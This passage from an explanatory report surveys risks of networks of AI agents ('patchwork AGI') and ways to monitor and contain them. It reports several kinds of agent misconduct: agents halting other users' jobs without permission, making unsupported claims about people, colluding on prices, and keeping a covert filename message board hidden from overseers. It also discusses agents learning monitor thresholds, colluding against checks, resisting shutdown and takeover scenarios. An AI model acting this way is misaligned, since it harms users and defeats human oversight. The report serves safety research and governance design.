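The result depends on the questions, and Bridgeford and Helm say there is little guidance on how wide a range of questions is enough. The test also shows only that behaviour changed, which could be because of a new model, a new tool or different data. If a better orchestrator makes a network more capable while its workers stay the same, the workers' answers won't reveal the change, but putting the questions to the whole network as if it were one agent might reveal it.

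Agents that learn from one another change all the time, which makes it hard to choose a baseline. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, borrowed a method from factory quality control. It summarises the network's behaviour as a single number and raises an alarm when that number falls outside

mean ± k × standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation come from a reference period, and a smaller k makes the alarm more sensitive. In a simulation with a fixed reference period, ordinary learning kept setting off the alarm. When the reference period moved forward with time, most of these false alarms disappeared, but the monitor missed harmful change that was gradual enough. Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off. That would be a serious problem for detecting patchwork AGI, since its abilities may accumulate slowly.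 A monitor could run both versions and ask people to investigate when only the fixed one raises an alarm, though this would take a lot of their time.

### Too many groups to test

Earlier work found that people could carry out harmful tasks by combining models that had each been judged safe. Testing every possible combination would be the obvious answer, but there are far too many. The number of groups of k agents that n agents can form is

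n! / (k!(n − k)!)

One hundred agents can form 75,287,520 different groups of five. Testing these groups one after another, at one minute each, would take 143 years. Adding one agent would create another 3,921,225 groups. These figures don't include groups of other sizes or the different ways to divide the work within each group.

An evaluator could test a random sample of groups. If all m groups in the sample pass, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the share of dangerous groups is below 3/m. So if 10,000 groups pass, as many as 22,600 of the 75 million could still be dangerous. Sampling can find common dangers but is likely to miss rare dangerous combinations. The evaluator could improve the odds of finding these by choosing groups of agents who together have the skills for a harmful task, as in the coalition model of Bachrach and Rosenschein, but this requires an accurate list of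 each agent's skills.

Testing only the groups that actually form takes much less work. If each of the 100 agents joins ten groups of five in a month, there are at most 200 groups to test. But a group may cause harm before anyone tests it, unless its operator withholds dangerous tools until it passes. Replacing one member also creates a new group, to which the old result may not apply.

*Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) tested how well agents can persuade, deceive and coerce one another, and found that these abilities vary with which models are paired. A result for one pair therefore can't be assumed to hold for others, and even ten models form 45 pairs to test.

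### Testing whole systems

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends putting all the agents in a sandbox, arranged as they will be in use, and letting them interact for many rounds. Some failures take time to develop and wouldn't show up in a question-and-answer test. Sandbox testing is practical for a directed swarm, but nobody could copy a whole open population into a sandbox.

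The evaluator has to score the whole system. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (2026) proposes judging the combined record of every agent's actions and messages. It also recommends introducing faults on purpose, such as by breaking one agent or a communication channel, and recording whether the system detects the fault, contains the damage or recovers.

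This technique could also help confirm an intelligence core. If removing four closely linked agents from a network of 100 sharply reduces its success, while removing any other four has little effect, the network's ability probably depends on those four. But they might only be a bottleneck, like a router. The evaluator could check by replacing them with ordinary agents in the same positions.

### Evasion, copies and private traffic

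Agents that know a threshold may learn to stay just below it. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want monitors to keep some measures hidden and change them over time. The measures could include sudden increases in trading, control of computing resources or the rate at which agents create new agents. Some would also trigger automatic halts.

Hiding the thresholds also creates problems. An honest company can't check in advance whether its agents comply, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the monitor treats everyone alike. Agents may still work out a threshold from repeated interventions. Publishing the general rules while hiding the exact thresholds might reduce the first two problems, but it would also give agents more information for working out the thresholds.

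Copying and deleting agents makes the graph unreliable. If an operator deletes its agents after each task and starts new ones with the same memories, a stable core would look like a series of unrelated, short-lived groups. Fifty copies of one agent could look like a large team with varied skills. Tomašev and colleagues note that existing graph methods would need to account for this. A monitor would probably have to track owners, models and shared memories as well as individual agents.

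A monitor also has to see the messages between agents. A model provider can see the requests agents make to its own models, but may not see the messages those agents send to agents that use a competitor's models. If a company runs open models on its own machines, outsiders may see none of the messages. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which examines how outsiders might detect AI that has escaped human control, suggests combining agents' outputs with data on infrastructure spending and on how people have deployed the agents. Spending is useful evidence because computing takes physical resources that an agent can't fully hide. But heavy computer use doesn't reveal much about its purpose, so this evidence could lead to many false alarms.

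Agents may also communicate through channels that nobody thought to watch. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) describes OpenAI agents that used filenames as a hidden message board. OpenAI cleared the board without detecting it, and the agents eventually set it up again. OpenAI had turned off its monitoring systems for those evaluations, so the incident doesn't show whether monitoring would have caught the message board.

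### Developers' tests of agent teams in 2026

Developers have begun to test teams of agents, though mostly for performance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that a team of ten agents scored 93.6% on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research. The team beat the best single agent by 3.1 percentage points and was several times faster, but it cost more. The card puts these results in its chapter on capabilities, separately from its evaluations of catastrophic risk. Anthropic's risk assessment "begins with capability evaluations of individual models". In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 again listed its team tests under capabilities. Those tests used ProgramBench, in which agents rebuild a program without seeing its source code.

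Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that current evaluations fail to measure what groups of agents can do or are inclined to do. The August search for security flaws partly fills this gap. It compared a group of agents with agents working independently at finding flaws, a potentially dangerous skill because attackers can use the flaws too. This is close to a test of the first signal. But all the agents in each run used the same model and belonged to one company, so the search is weak evidence about a network of different specialists.

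The other three signals appear to be untested on real networks of AI agents. No one seems to have measured whether a network's abilities cover the full range of cognitive work, or whether a rising rate of useful combinations comes before a jump in ability. Researchers have methods for finding dense groups, but they still need to show that these groups supply much of a network's problem-solving ability. A directed swarm would be a good place to start, because its operator has the full message log and can remove agents to see what the swarm can no longer do.

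## How networks of individually safe agents can cause harm

Agents that pass every individual safety test can still cause harm together. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) divide these failures by the agents' goals. In miscoordination, agents have the same goal but fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals reach a result that could have been better for some of them without being worse for the rest, so the term covers waste as well as hostility. In collusion, agents cooperate when they ought to compete or check one another.

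Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors, several of which get worse as a network grows. A small change in who communicates with whom can change how the whole network behaves. Agents can react to one another faster than people can step in. If thousands of agents run on the same model, they share its faults and may all fail at once. If companies keep whichever agents earn the most, agents that exploit others can spread even if no one designed them to do so.

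### Agents with the same goal

Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, which have drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which have them pull over to the left. Together, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while copies without that training failed in two. Each trained copy followed a sensible rule, and testing either one alone would not have revealed a problem.

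Agents can also fail because they are too similar. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs. Groups using Sol, one of the models tested, averaged 5.12 jobs when all nine prompts contained the same number and 7.25 when each contained a different number. Agents requested one of the resources about equally often in both cases (160 and 158 times out of 216), so the improvement came from how the requests were spread across groups. Riedl's personas may have helped in the number-guessing game for the same reason.

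### When nobody is responsible for the whole

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) examined a less obvious kind of miscoordination. They asked either one agent or a team to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. In each team, a project manager agent split the work into eight modules, and the eight coding agents could not message one another. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model.

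The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000, and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27. Even with no false alarms, the average cost would be $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between the two goals.

Teams usually chose less safely than single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, five with Opus 4.1 and one with Sonnet 4.6.

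In a second task, agents recommended 50 news articles from a set of 90 that was half misinformation. The most popular articles were mostly false, so agents again had to choose between safety and business. This time Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's result on one task was therefore a poor predictor of how its teams would behave on the other.

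Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem for someone else. A coder who has finished one module may never run the whole program, or may notice that it misses sick patients and treat that as another agent's job. To measure this, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the whole program (T), discovered harm (D) or tried to fix it (F). They then fitted

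safety score = effect of the team's design + effect of the model + 0.096T − 0.176D + 0.358F

where T, D and F are each one or zero, and the score is the share of sepsis cases caught. Discovering harm goes with a lower score unless someone tries to fix it, presumably because bad programs give agents more harm to discover.

The table shows each arrangement's gain over the ordinary team in percentage points, averaged over the five models. The middle column shows how much of the sepsis gain remains after allowing for testing, discovery and fixing.

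| Arrangement | Sepsis gain | Sepsis gain remaining | News gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 | 12.4 |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 | 8.5 |

The three behaviours account for 84% of the single agent's advantage on sepsis but only 16% on news, where the result was not statistically significant. Diffusion of responsibility is therefore a good explanation for the sepsis gap but a weak one for the news gap. The researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them, so even the sepsis result doesn't prove that they caused the gap.

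The safety lead was a coder responsible for the whole system and permitted to change any file. The safety document, which the manager wrote before dividing the work, seems to have made the coders more cautious without making them test more. Using both the lead and the document was the most reliable remedy. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems.

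The third kind of task was writing consulting proposals. With Opus 4.1, teams of 11 or 12 agents were clearly less ethical than a single agent. With Opus 4.7, they were somewhat less ethical. An independent ethics lead and a safety document again worked best together.

The scores measure caution more than good judgement, since a program that treated every patient would score 100% for safety. A team that favoured the cost target was also following one of its instructions. But the comparison with a single agent is still useful, because a company that tested the model alone would expect a team to balance safety and cost in roughly the same way. Telling every agent to step outside its assignment is not clearly safer, because agents that change one another's work whenever they see a problem could cause new ones.

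### One agent for everyone or one agent each

Srinivasan's teams had one employer, whereas *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that serve different people but share a resource. This is closer to the open networks that worry Tomašev and colleagues. The study compared a coordinator agent that served all the users with a team in which each user had their own agent and the agents could message each other. It covered 77 scenarios in four settings. The models were Anthropic's Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, two versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol and Terra) and Qwen3.8-max, though not every setting used all five.

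In the first setting, four to 16 researchers shared an overnight budget of AI tokens too small for all their jobs. In the second, four programmers had to get their fixes into a software release before a deadline. In the third, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic, and the agents had to move routine patients to make room. The table shows results for the two Claude models. The first two rows show the value of completed work as a share of the best possible value. The last row shows the share of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

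| Shared resource | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Release queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

Many agents in the token setting did nothing. As teams grew from four users to 16, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% with Sol. Others stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission. GPT and Qwen agents did this 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, Sonnet 5 agents did it 0.59 times, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so an operator who looked only at total output might reward it.

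At the clinic, the problem was often that agents failed to act on information they had. When a patient's details arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 70% of cases and the coordinator in 85%. For 80% of the patients the team missed, at least one agent had all the facts by the end. Messaging did not necessarily help, as Opus 5 teams that shared only patient notes and the calendar did better than teams that could also send messages (81.0% against 69.5%).

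In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip, and one user had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. Coordinators honoured the request about twice as often as teams. In at least 94% of completed team runs, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had seen it when it ordered in only 47% to 67%, because it often ordered before reading its messages. Claude agents also made unsupported claims about people in more than half of the team runs.

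Different remedies worked in different settings. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages made 73% of failed Opus 5 runs succeed, compared with 46% when the researchers just reran them. A team lead told to rank jobs by value outperformed the coordinator on the token budget with four or eight users, but not with 16. At the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised Opus 5 teams to 95%, compared with 84% for the coordinator, which did not have those instructions.

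These results suggest that much of the harm comes from missing rules rather than from agents serving people separately. But users who don't know one another may have no common operator to write those rules, and they may have good reasons not to give one coordinator all their private information.

### Prices that rise without an agreement

Sellers' agents can harm buyers by cooperating with each other. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated market in which two simple pricing algorithms competed. Each chose one of 15 prices in every period and could see the previous period's prices. They could not communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate.

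The algorithms used Q-learning, a form of trial and error. Each kept a table of estimates Q(s, a), the long-run profit it could expect from charging price a when the previous prices were s. There were 225 possible pairs of previous prices, so the table had 3,375 entries. After each period, the algorithm updated one of them:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [profit now + δ × best Q(s′, a′)]

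Here s′ is the latest pair of prices and a′ is a possible next price. The learning rate α sets how quickly new results replace old ones, and δ sets how much future profit counts. The algorithms chose prices at random at first, then increasingly chose the price with the highest estimate.

Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome as

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

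which is zero under full competition and one if the sellers do as well as a monopoly. In their main experiment the gain was 85%. It fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, since badly trained algorithms might fail to find a better price. To test for collusion, the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its price in response, and both then returned to high prices, usually within five to seven periods. This punishment made the original cut unprofitable more than 95% of the time. When the researchers lowered δ from 0.95 to 0.35, which made future punishment matter much less, the profit gain dropped to 16%. This suggests the algorithms had kept prices high because they had learned that undercutting would be punished.

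At one typical setting, they took about 850,000 periods on average to learn this, or about 590 days with one price change a minute. *Artificial Collusion* argues that learning this slow doesn't matter to a real firm, and that the result depends on competitors committing to the same algorithm.

Language models largely remove the first objection, because they need no special training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents, told to maximise long-run profit, set prices for 300 periods. The agents soon charged more than the competitive price. Agents whose prompt repeated the importance of profit earned close to monopoly profits. Those reminded that lower prices bring more sales charged less, but still more than the competitive price. Agents set higher prices when the researchers replaced their notes with a sentence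 about avoiding a price war, so concern about price wars was at least part of the cause. The high prices persisted with GPT-5.2 and when the competing firms used different pricing agents. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents instead avoided competition by dividing up the markets for several products.

There is some evidence from real markets too. Hammond and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, which found that adopting pricing algorithms raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two competitors. This is consistent with collusion, but unlike Calvano and colleagues, the researchers could not observe the algorithms' strategies.

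### Errors and instructions that spread

A network can also spread one agent's mistake to other agents. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles, then answer factual questions using each version. Accuracy fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Each rewrite lowered accuracy by only about 6% on average, which could be easy to miss when checking a single rewrite. Unlike in the earlier comparisons of error rates in teams, the agents here pass their mistakes on.

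Malicious instructions can spread in a similar way. Agents read web pages, messages and shared files, and they don't always distinguish information from commands. If an agent follows a harmful instruction and copies it into something that others read, they may follow it too. The number of further agents that each affected agent affects is roughly

R = number of readers × chance that each one follows and passes on the instruction

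When R is below one, the problem stops spreading after affecting 1/(1 − R) agents on average. With five readers and a 10% chance, R is 0.5 and the average is two agents. With 15 readers and the same chance, R is 1.5, and the instruction can spread through much of the network even though no agent has become less secure. A shared file is especially risky because it can have thousands of readers. In a simulation described by Hammond and colleagues, a single malicious image could compromise up to a million agents, and the number of steps needed grew only with the logarithm of the network's size.

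Agents can also amplify one another's actions. Suppose one seller always charges 1% less than its rival, while the rival always charges 30% more than the first. Every round multiplies the price by about 1.29 (0.99 × 1.3), so it soon becomes absurd. Something like this happened on Amazon in 2011, when two pricing programs offered a biology textbook for $24 million. In the much more serious flash crash of 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Trading algorithms contributed to the crash, although later studies concluded that they didn't start it.

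### Which harms need general capability

None of these harms requires a patchwork AGI. Calvano's algorithms were little more than tables of numbers, and the Amazon programs were probably even simpler. More capable agents have also caused harm outside experiments. Paliskara and colleagues mention a swarm of agents that hijacked a public wiki in 2026.

Some serious dangers require a combination of skills but not general capability. Hammond and colleagues give the example of narrow systems that plan research, predict the properties of molecules and work out how to make them. Together, these systems might design dangerous chemicals, even if the network could do little else. A safety policy that applies only once a network reaches AGI would not cover this danger.

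General capability matters more for harms that require planning far ahead and dealing with unexpected obstacles. A network that tried to gain resources, avoid shutdown and defeat people's attempts to stop it would need many different skills. It might also have a goal that none of its members has. In 2025, Hammond and colleagues called this possibility speculative and knew of no obviously risky example among advanced AI agents.

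Greater capability will affect these harms differently. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as agents get better at communicating, but warn that conflict and collusion could get worse, because more capable agents can pursue their own interests more effectively. The first prediction looks doubtful for diffusion of responsibility. Mythos Preview was the most capable model Srinivasan and colleagues tested, and on the sepsis task its teams fell furthest below the single agent.

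## Whether the distributed path is safer than the single-system path

Judging whether a patchwork AGI would be more dangerous than a monolithic one requires comparing two systems that can do the same work. Pointing to the harms that networks of agents cause isn't enough, because a monolithic AGI could do great harm too. The comparison also has to specify the kind of network, since directed swarms and open populations pose different problems.

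### Regulating messages instead of thoughts

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a network of agents may be a "more governable substrate" than a single AGI. The developer of a single AGI has to shape reasoning inside a neural network, where researchers can follow only part of it. In a network of agents, some of that reasoning has to pass between agents as messages, payments and requests, which overseers can record, restrict or slow down. If an agent that designs molecules has to ask another agent to order chemicals, a checkpoint between them can stop a dangerous order even if nobody understands either agent's reasoning.

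A monolithic AGI would also have to order the chemicals, and its developer could put a checkpoint at that step too. A network allows additional checks earlier, when its agents exchange plans and partial results that a single model could keep internal.

That advantage is small if agents do most of their thinking between messages, as they probably did in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort. Even there, reading all 2.7 million messages at ten seconds each would take one person 7,500 hours, or more than three and a half working years. The messages may also be hard to understand. Drexler sees strong advantages in letting AI systems exchange lists of numbers instead of words. Other AI systems might be able to explain these messages to people, but he thinks it would be unwise to rely on that.

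The argument also assumes that somebody has built the controls. Tomašev and colleagues reach their conclusion about a market designed with safety in mind, and a network that formed without a plan would lack those controls. In 2026 the operator of a directed swarm has the message logs and the authority to act on them, but nobody has both for the wider population of agents, which run on different companies' models and often on private machines.

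### Agents that check one another

A network's members could also monitor one another. Many researchers doubt that this would work with very capable AI, because they expect the systems to collude and act as one. Drexler disputed this in *Applying superintelligence without collusion* (2022) and *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). He argues that a well-arranged group can give trustworthy answers even if none of its members is trustworthy alone.

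Suppose a government wants to protect its power grid from attack. In Drexler's arrangement, several models compete to propose plans while others look for flaws. Officials choose a plan, advised by AI systems that compete to point out problems. Specialised agents then carry out the steps within a fixed budget and schedule, and separate systems monitor the work and report to the officials. The planners could deceive the officials only if the critics, advisers and monitors cooperated.

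Drexler lists the conditions that make such cooperation easier or harder:

| Feature | Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | Few | Many |
| Effect of a defector | The plot can succeed without everyone | One defector ruins the plot |
| Similarity | Shared histories and goals | Different histories and opposing goals |
| Communication | Any agent can contact any other | A few restricted channels |
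| Decisions | Repeated, with visible actions | Made once, with little visible |
| Knowledge of the situation | Shared by everyone | Different for each agent |

He adds that developers have practical reasons to choose most of the right-hand column anyway. For example, varied proposals and independent critics improve the answers, and components with fewer connections depend less on one another.

A simple model shows why numbers and diversity matter. Suppose an agent gains V if a plot succeeds, loses L if another agent exposes it, and earns R for exposing it first. If s is the chance that all the other agents stay silent, joining the plot pays only when

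sV − (1 − s)L > R

With V and L at 10 and R at 1, joining the plot is worthwhile only if s is above 0.55. If each of the others independently stays silent 90% of the time, s is 0.59 with five other agents and 0.12 with 20, so joining is worthwhile in the small group but not in the large one. But if the others are copies of the agent, they will probably make the same choice, so an agent that joins can expect them to stay silent, however many there are.

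Critics object that highly intelligent agents could solve this problem by reasoning about each other. If they would all do better by cooperating, each could predict the others' choices and join once enough of them seemed likely to do the same. In the model, this raises s even if the agents never communicate. Developers could give the agents conflicting goals to prevent this, but nobody can yet set a model's goals precisely enough. The conflict would have to be almost total, because two agents that want different things can still gain by taking control and sharing it.

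Drexler thinks that only something like a theorem would justify dismissing such a promising approach, and he expects deliberate diversity to make cooperation between AIs very fragile. Neither side has a proof. The experiments on pricing algorithms fit his list fairly well. The algorithms were few and similar, they could see each other's past prices, and their extra profit shrank as the number of sellers grew. But they were far too simple to show how superintelligent agents would behave.

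Most teams of agents in 2026 don't meet Drexler's conditions. They are often copies of one model that work together over many rounds and message one another freely. Copies may be less likely to work at cross purposes, but their tendency to agree also makes them poor checks on one another. Drexler's argument also concerns systems that answer questions using information their developers control. An agent that browses the web and keeps its own memory is much harder to isolate.

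Checks can fail even when agents don't collude. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that when agents share a weakness, their mistakes can look like agreement. An overseer who sees several confident approvals and no objections may conclude that the work is sound. Using models from different companies should help, but probably less than expected, because leading models share many errors.

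### What changes when the general system is a group

*AGIs as collectives* (Richard Ngo, 2020) compares a group of AGIs with a single AGI that can do the same amount of intellectual work. Each member of the group is generally intelligent, so the group is not a patchwork. But the members may start out as copies, which makes the analysis useful for thinking about today's swarms.

Ngo thought a group might be easier to understand, because its members need a common language and overseers can limit how much they send. A reader of his post pointed out that tight limits encourage agents to compress their messages, and that well-compressed data looks like noise to anyone who can't decode it.

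A group of agents can also reorganise itself, while training largely fixes how the parts of a single model fit together. This could help people repair a faulty group. It could also let the group improve itself by changing which agents communicate with each other, without retraining any of them.

Correcting a group's goals may be harder than correcting a single model's. A developer can retrain a single model on a new objective, but when a group fails, it is hard to tell which members to change. If one agent's attempts to learn a new skill disrupt the others, the whole group's reward falls, and the agent learns to stop trying. Moonshot avoided much of this problem by training only the orchestrator, but an open network has no developer who could do that.

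Ngo expected a group to be less goal-directed than an equally capable single system, because its members' goals may conflict. But competition can push a group towards behaviour that is dangerous to outsiders, much as competition between human companies makes life more dangerous for chimpanzees. He concluded that the danger would depend mainly on how developers trained the members, and that if the training was the same, it was much less clear which kind of AGI was safer. One reader doubted that being less goal-directed would make an AGI safer, because perhaps only a few designs are safe.

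Divided goals also protect people only as long as the division lasts. Some alignment researchers and commentators think it plausible that sub-agents would merge under enough training, and that the one with the most stable goals would take over. Others expect specialised parts to survive because working in parallel is more efficient than sending everything through one centre.

A group can act as one without merging. Companies carry out plans even when their staff disagree, and an orchestrator can hold the only long-term goal while its workers do short tasks. Internal conflict could still ruin a complicated plan. For example, one part might gain control of the group's priorities and keep everyone working on a problem that no longer matters. But if many developers build such systems, some will probably coordinate better than others.

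Directed swarms in 2026 offer little of this protection. When a company trains an orchestrator on the final result, as Moonshot does, it pushes the whole swarm towards a single objective. The agents on Moltbook were much less unified, but they achieved very little together. A network with general capability would have to coordinate better than they did, by following a common plan or trading in a market.

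### Competition with nobody in charge

A market can be dangerous even if none of its members wants to cause harm. The AI researcher Andrew Critch described how in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his main story, companies begin using software that can do most of a manager's job:

1. Companies that automate make decisions faster, and those that hold back lose business.
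2. The automated companies trade more and more with one another and replace their remaining staff.
3. They switch to digital currencies, which leave regulators with few useful records.
4. People receive cheap goods, so it is hard to show in court that the companies are doing harm.
5. By the time people realise that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, they depend on them too much to stop them.
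6. The companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

Critch then varies the story so that engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or banks automate instead of being bypassed, but the ending stays the same. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends towards the same result whichever agents carry out the steps. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Similarly, if a government shuts down one automated company, its competitors take over its customers. Critch wants developers to align individual systems, but he also wants people to reduce the competitive pressure between them.

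Critch's story needs a reason why owners lose control of their companies' AIs. An AI that really served its owners would not let them suffocate, because it could compete as hard as its rivals and still spend some of the proceeds on keeping people alive. One possible reason is that each board stops reviewing its AI's decisions because the reviews slow the company down, even though every board would prefer that all boards kept reviewing.

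How much this matters depends on how much human review slows a company's growth. Suppose two companies start at the same size, and one grows by 20% a year without review. If review slows the other's growth to 18%, that company will still make up 38% of their combined size after 30 years. If review slows its growth to 10%, its share will be about 7%. Owners who keep human review can survive in the market in the first case, but in the second they need a rule that binds their competitors too.

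Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this concern beyond companies. Institutions serve people partly because they depend on people as workers, customers and voters. If AI does the work and makes more of the decisions, that dependence weakens. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, summarises how the same thing could happen in culture, through large amounts of AI-generated content, and in government, through an efficient AI bureaucracy with little room for democratic participation. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours notes in *Gradual disempowerment* that people could lose power this way even if developers prevented AI systems from seeking power.

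The process could start before AI can replace people entirely. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first compete against teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams are more productive but their work reflects human values less well, important work could become less aligned with those values while people are still taking part in it.

A monolithic AGI could create the same competition among its customers if its developer rented it to every company and government department. But that developer could change or withdraw the system, and a court or government would know whom to hold responsible. Tomašev and colleagues warn of a "problem of many hands" in open networks, where so many agents and owners contribute to a result that it is hard to hold any of them to account. General capability might also emerge in such a network without anyone noticing, so nobody would know that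 stronger rules were needed.

Networks in 2026 only partly fit Critch's story. Companies already compete to automate, but agents still depend on people for open-ended judgement, and as of 2025 few of them mainly served other software. The lack of accountability is a more immediate problem for open populations, but it is less serious for a directed swarm because one company chose the swarm's goal and can stop it.

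### Shutdown, speed and power

Neither kind of network that exists in 2026 has reached AGI, but both give some idea of how a patchwork might differ from a monolith:

| | Single general model | Directed swarm | Open network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity | One set of strengths and faults | Often copies of one model | Many owners and tools, but often the same few models |
| Visibility | Developer can record its actions, but not all its reasoning | Operator can also record messages between agents | Nobody sees all the messages |
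| Shutdown | Developer can withdraw it if nobody else has a copy | Operator can stop every agent | Many owners or model providers have to act |
| Speed of change | New abilities can arrive with a new model | They can also arrive with a new orchestrator | They may build up slowly or spread suddenly |
| Power | Held by the developer | Held by the operator | Shared among owners, model providers and whoever runs the market |

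People can shut down a dangerous part of a network and leave the rest running. This could be valuable if hospitals and banks relied on the system, because people might hesitate to turn off a single AGI that did everything. But stopping one agent doesn't stop the work it has handed to others. If an agent delegates to five others, and each new agent does the same for two more rounds, the job involves 156 agents. If each independently has a 99% chance of receiving and obeying an order to stop, the chance that all of them stop is only 21%. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want the system to track every task that an agent starts or delegates. An operator can do this inside its own swarm, but an open network would need a shared tracking system that worked across companies.

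Dependence on a few models can make a network of agents easier to shut down. If thousands of agents run on one company's closed model, that company can cut them all off at once, whoever owns them. Nobody can cut off agents running on open models this way, because the agents' owners have their own copies of the models. More varied models would be better checks on one another, but they would also make a complete shutdown harder.

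A gradual build-up of abilities would give people time to respond if somebody measured it. But agents can act much faster than institutions. Critch imagines a "flash economy" in which trading agents have deals with almost every major company by day 150 and begin covering the Earth with factories in the second year. The dates are fictional, but the story illustrates how a network could outpace governments without any single agent planning it. Market rules could slow agents down if agents couldn't simply move to a market without them, but nothing in 2026 prevents such moves on every network.

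The distributed path would spread power more widely only if different people controlled the models, the computing resources and the orchestrators. A company that owns a directed swarm of 10,000 agents has as much control over them as it would over one model with the same abilities. In an open network, a successful group of agents could outcompete the others and use its resources to resist correction. Tomašev and colleagues want to limit how much power any group can gather, but somebody has to enforce those limits, along with identity checks and emergency stops. They acknowledge that powerful people, or the patchwork AGI itself, could take over the enforcement system and use it against everyone else. The central controls that would make a network governable could therefore concentrate power, which is one of the main dangers of a single-system AGI.

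## Containing an agent economy in a sandbox

A network of agents is easier to govern than a single AGI only if somebody builds controls into the market where the agents trade. The design that Tomašev and colleagues propose for that market builds on *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), published three months before the patchwork AGI paper. *Virtual Agent Economies* describes a "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another.

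Sandbox economies differ in origin and permeability. People can build one deliberately, or it can form spontaneously as companies adopt agents. Permeability is how much the economy inside the sandbox and the world outside can affect each other.

| | Low permeability | High permeability |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | A closed test market with play money | A supervised market whose agents can buy real goods |
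| Spontaneous | Agents that mostly trade with one another because dealing with people is awkward | Agents that do business all over the open internet |

Unless something changes, Tomašev and colleagues expect the agent economy to end up in the bottom right corner, as the ordinary economy with agents in it. No single company can make it less permeable, because even if one company keeps its agents behind a boundary, its competitors' agents still use the same websites and banks. Part of this economy already exists. By September 2026, the brokerage Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts for trading by AI agents.

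The aim is partial separation, because a completely sealed economy would be useless. One option is to give agents their own currency. People could supervise its exchange for ordinary money, which might stop a crash inside the sandbox from spreading.

### One purchase, step by step

The patchwork AGI paper turns this idea into a design with several boundaries. Suppose a small manufacturer asks its agent to find a cheaper supplier of cardboard boxes.

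1. **Local sandbox:** the agent runs in its own closed environment and can contact the market only after passing local safety checks.
2. **Checked interface:** the agent can't browse the web. It requests suppliers' prices through an approved gateway, which looks for hidden instructions in the pages and removes them.
3. **Market:** the agent pays a second agent to compare the quotes, and the market records the deal.
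4. **Human approval:** the agent drafts an order for $8,000, and a person approves or rejects it.
5. **Outside effect:** the payment leaves the sandbox and the supplier sends the boxes.

Tomašev and colleagues accept that strict containment of a single agent may be impossible, which is one reason to have several boundaries. But the boundaries have to fail independently. If three independent checks each miss 10% of harmful orders, one in 1,000 gets past all three. If all three checks use the same model, they could miss the same orders, and close to one in ten could get through.

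### Limits inside the market

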